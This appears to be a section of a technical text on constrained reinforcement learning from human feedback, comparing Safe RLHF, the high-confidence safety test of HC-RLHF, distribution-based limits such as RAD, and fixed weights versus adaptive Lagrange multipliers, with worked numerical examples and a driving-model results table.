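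Other work also uses separate signals. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) describes a similar version of GRPO with one multiplier per constraint, and *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026) tests the method of Girgis and colleagues on agents that choose clinical actions. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) also maximises one main objective and sets minimum levels for the others, but seeks a guarantee for the final policy rather than for an average over training.

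Separate standardisation doesn't help when violations are rare. If a model breaks a rule in 1% of its responses, a group of eight contains no violation 92% of the time. All eight costs are then zero, so the group provides no information about how to avoid the violation.

### A safety test that training can fail

Safe RLHF adjusts the multiplier to meet the limit but doesn't check the final policy statistically. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add such a check. Their method, HC-RLHF, works as follows:

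1. Set aside some of the prompts for a safety test.
2. Train on the rest with a Lagrange multiplier, but apply the limit to a pessimistic estimate of the cost, which adds a multiple of its standard deviation to the average.
3. Generate a response to each of the $m$ held-out prompts, and calculate the average $\bar c$ and standard deviation $s$ of the predicted costs.
4. Return the policy only if

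$$\bar c + t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}\, \frac{s}{\sqrt{m}} \le d.$$

Here $t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}$ is a value from Student's t-distribution, and $\delta$ is the largest acceptable probability of returning a policy whose expected predicted cost exceeds the limit. If the policy fails the test, the algorithm returns no solution, and the developer might keep the original model.

With 4,000 held-out prompts, a standard deviation of 5 and $\delta = 0.1$, the average must be about 0.10 below the limit, or 0.65 below with only 100 prompts. The guarantee also assumes that the developer doesn't keep testing policies until one passes. If ten unsafe policies each have a 10% chance of passing a fresh test, there is a 65% chance that at least one will.

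In 30 trials with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, HC-RLHF never returned a policy that exceeded the limit. This implies a failure rate below about 9.5% with 95% confidence, just enough to support the promised maximum of 10%. But every policy passed the test, so the trials don't show how well the test rejects unsafe ones. In a separate experiment with a 3-billion-parameter model, Chittepu and colleagues tried limits of 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12. Safe RLHF exceeded the two strictest limits and HC-RLHF met all five, but each result comes from a single training run.

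GPT-4 also compared the two methods' responses to 100 new prompts. For harmlessness, it rated HC-RLHF higher on 46 prompts and Safe RLHF higher on 29, and rated them equal on the rest. For helpfulness, it rated HC-RLHF higher on 55 and Safe RLHF higher on 30. This suggests that the pessimistic limit need not make a model less helpful. But these results can't be compared directly with the drop in harmful responses from 53.08% to 2.45%, which came from human labels on a different model.

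The guarantee in HC-RLHF applies only to predicted cost, so responses that meet the limit may still be harmful. Testing on held-out prompts doesn't correct the cost model's errors, because the same model scores the responses to those prompts. The cost model also learns only from rankings, which don't determine which responses should score zero, so a limit of zero may not separate safe responses from unsafe ones.

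Human labels for the held-out responses would avoid both problems. If people judged reliably and found no harmful responses in a representative sample of 300, the true rate of harmful responses would be below about 1% with 95% confidence, whatever the cost model predicted.

### Rare harms and unfamiliar prompts

A policy's average cost can be within the limit even when a few of its responses are very harmful. Suppose 98% of responses have a cost of −5 and the other 2% have a cost of 20. The average is −4.5, so with a limit of zero and 4,000 test prompts, this policy would easily pass the HC-RLHF test. If a severe response occurs only once in 100,000 prompts, a test of that size has about a 4% chance of including one, but a service that answers a million prompts would produce about ten. The t-test also assumes that the average cost is roughly normally distributed, which is a poor approximation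 when a few very large costs dominate the average.

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, compare the whole distribution of costs with that of a reference policy. Let $Q_\pi(q)$ be the cost that a share $q$ of the policy's responses don't exceed. Their method, Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), requires

$$\int_0^1 \max\bigl(0,\ Q_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(q) - Q_\pi(q)\bigr)\, dq \ge \kappa,$$

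where $\kappa$ is the required improvement. They report less harm than with Safe RLHF, including on HarmBench, a separate set of harmful requests, while helpfulness remained competitive.

However, the formula only counts improvements, so the worst responses can still get worse. Suppose nine out of ten reference responses cost 0 and the tenth costs 10. A new policy lowers the nine to −2 but raises the tenth to 25. The improvement is $0.9 \times 2 = 1.8$, which satisfies the constraint if $\kappa = 1.5$. The average cost also falls, from 1 to 0.7. RAD can avoid this by giving more weight to the responses with the highest costs. If all the weight is on the worst tenth, the improvement is 0 and the new policy fails the constraint.

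*Every Sample Counts* (2026) instead sets a limit for each example in supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given answers. One version lets an example exceed its limit in exchange for a penalty. Setting limits per example prevents good results on some examples from hiding bad results on others, but the limits don't cover responses the model might give to new prompts.

Whether a model meets the limit also depends on which prompts people send. Suppose the average cost is −5 for ordinary prompts and 10 for attempts to provoke harmful responses. If 1% of test prompts are such attempts, the overall average is −4.85. If their share rises above a third after release, the average exceeds zero, even though the model hasn't changed. The HC-RLHF guarantee depends on this mix staying the same, and Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues acknowledge that users may rephrase requests to evade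 safeguards. A separate limit for each type of prompt would prevent harmless conversations from offsetting dangerous ones, but it wouldn't cover unanticipated types of attack.

### A fixed weight or a limit?

A fixed weighting of helpfulness and harm is easier to justify in RLHF than it was for the delivery robot. The robot's routes tied at the critical penalty, so a fixed weight couldn't identify the best safe mixture. In RLHF, the KL penalty makes the best policy for each weight unique. If a developer knew the right multiplier in advance and used it as a fixed weight, the best policy would therefore be the same as in the constrained problem. Training would also be simpler because the weight wouldn't change. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) proposes a fixed penalty in place of the adjustable multiplier.

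Choosing a limit on predicted cost isn't always easier than choosing a weight, because a developer may still have to tune the trade-off by trial and error. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) found that a looser limit made responses more helpful but less harmless, and used a limit of 1.495 because it gave a good balance.

As with the delivery robot, the advantage of a limit is that the multiplier adapts when the rewards change. In RLHF, rewards can change when developers retrain a reward model and its scores spread more widely.

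Dai and colleagues compared Safe RLHF with seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved one goal at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance, but the improvements were still smaller than Safe RLHF's in GPT-4's evaluations. A fixed weight can in theory give the same optimum, so Safe RLHF may have done better because the best fixed weight lies between those tested, or because changing the weight during training helps. Retraining with Safe RLHF's final multiplier as a fixed weight would help distinguish these explanations.

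Girgis and colleagues made a similar comparison with a 3-billion-parameter model that processes images and text and plans a car's path. The overall score combines safety, progress and comfort, and is zero for any scene in which the car breaks a major safety rule. All the GRPO versions in the table standardise each signal separately.

| Training | Overall score, real scenes | Overall score, synthetic scenes | Stays on drivable area, real scenes | Progress, real scenes |
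|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.651 | 0.444 | 78.9% | 0.836 |
| GRPO, equal weights | 0.490 | 0.370 | 66.1% | 0.954 |
| GRPO, tuned weights | 0.623 | 0.385 | 76.5% | 0.890 |
| GRPO, limits | 0.774 | 0.516 | 92.8% | 0.796 |
| PPO-Lagrangian, limits | 0.737 | 0.536 | 89.1% | 0.721 |

Both methods with limits scored better overall than the fixed weights but made slower progress. Training with the fixed weights left the model worse overall than before reinforcement learning. However, the designers chose only two sets of weights, so a wider search might have found better ones. The limits required 99% compliance with each of three safety rules, but on real test scenes, GRPO with limits avoided at-fault collisions 95.7% of the time and stayed on the drivable area 92.8% of the time. On synthetic scenes, these figures fell to 85.3% and 83.0%.
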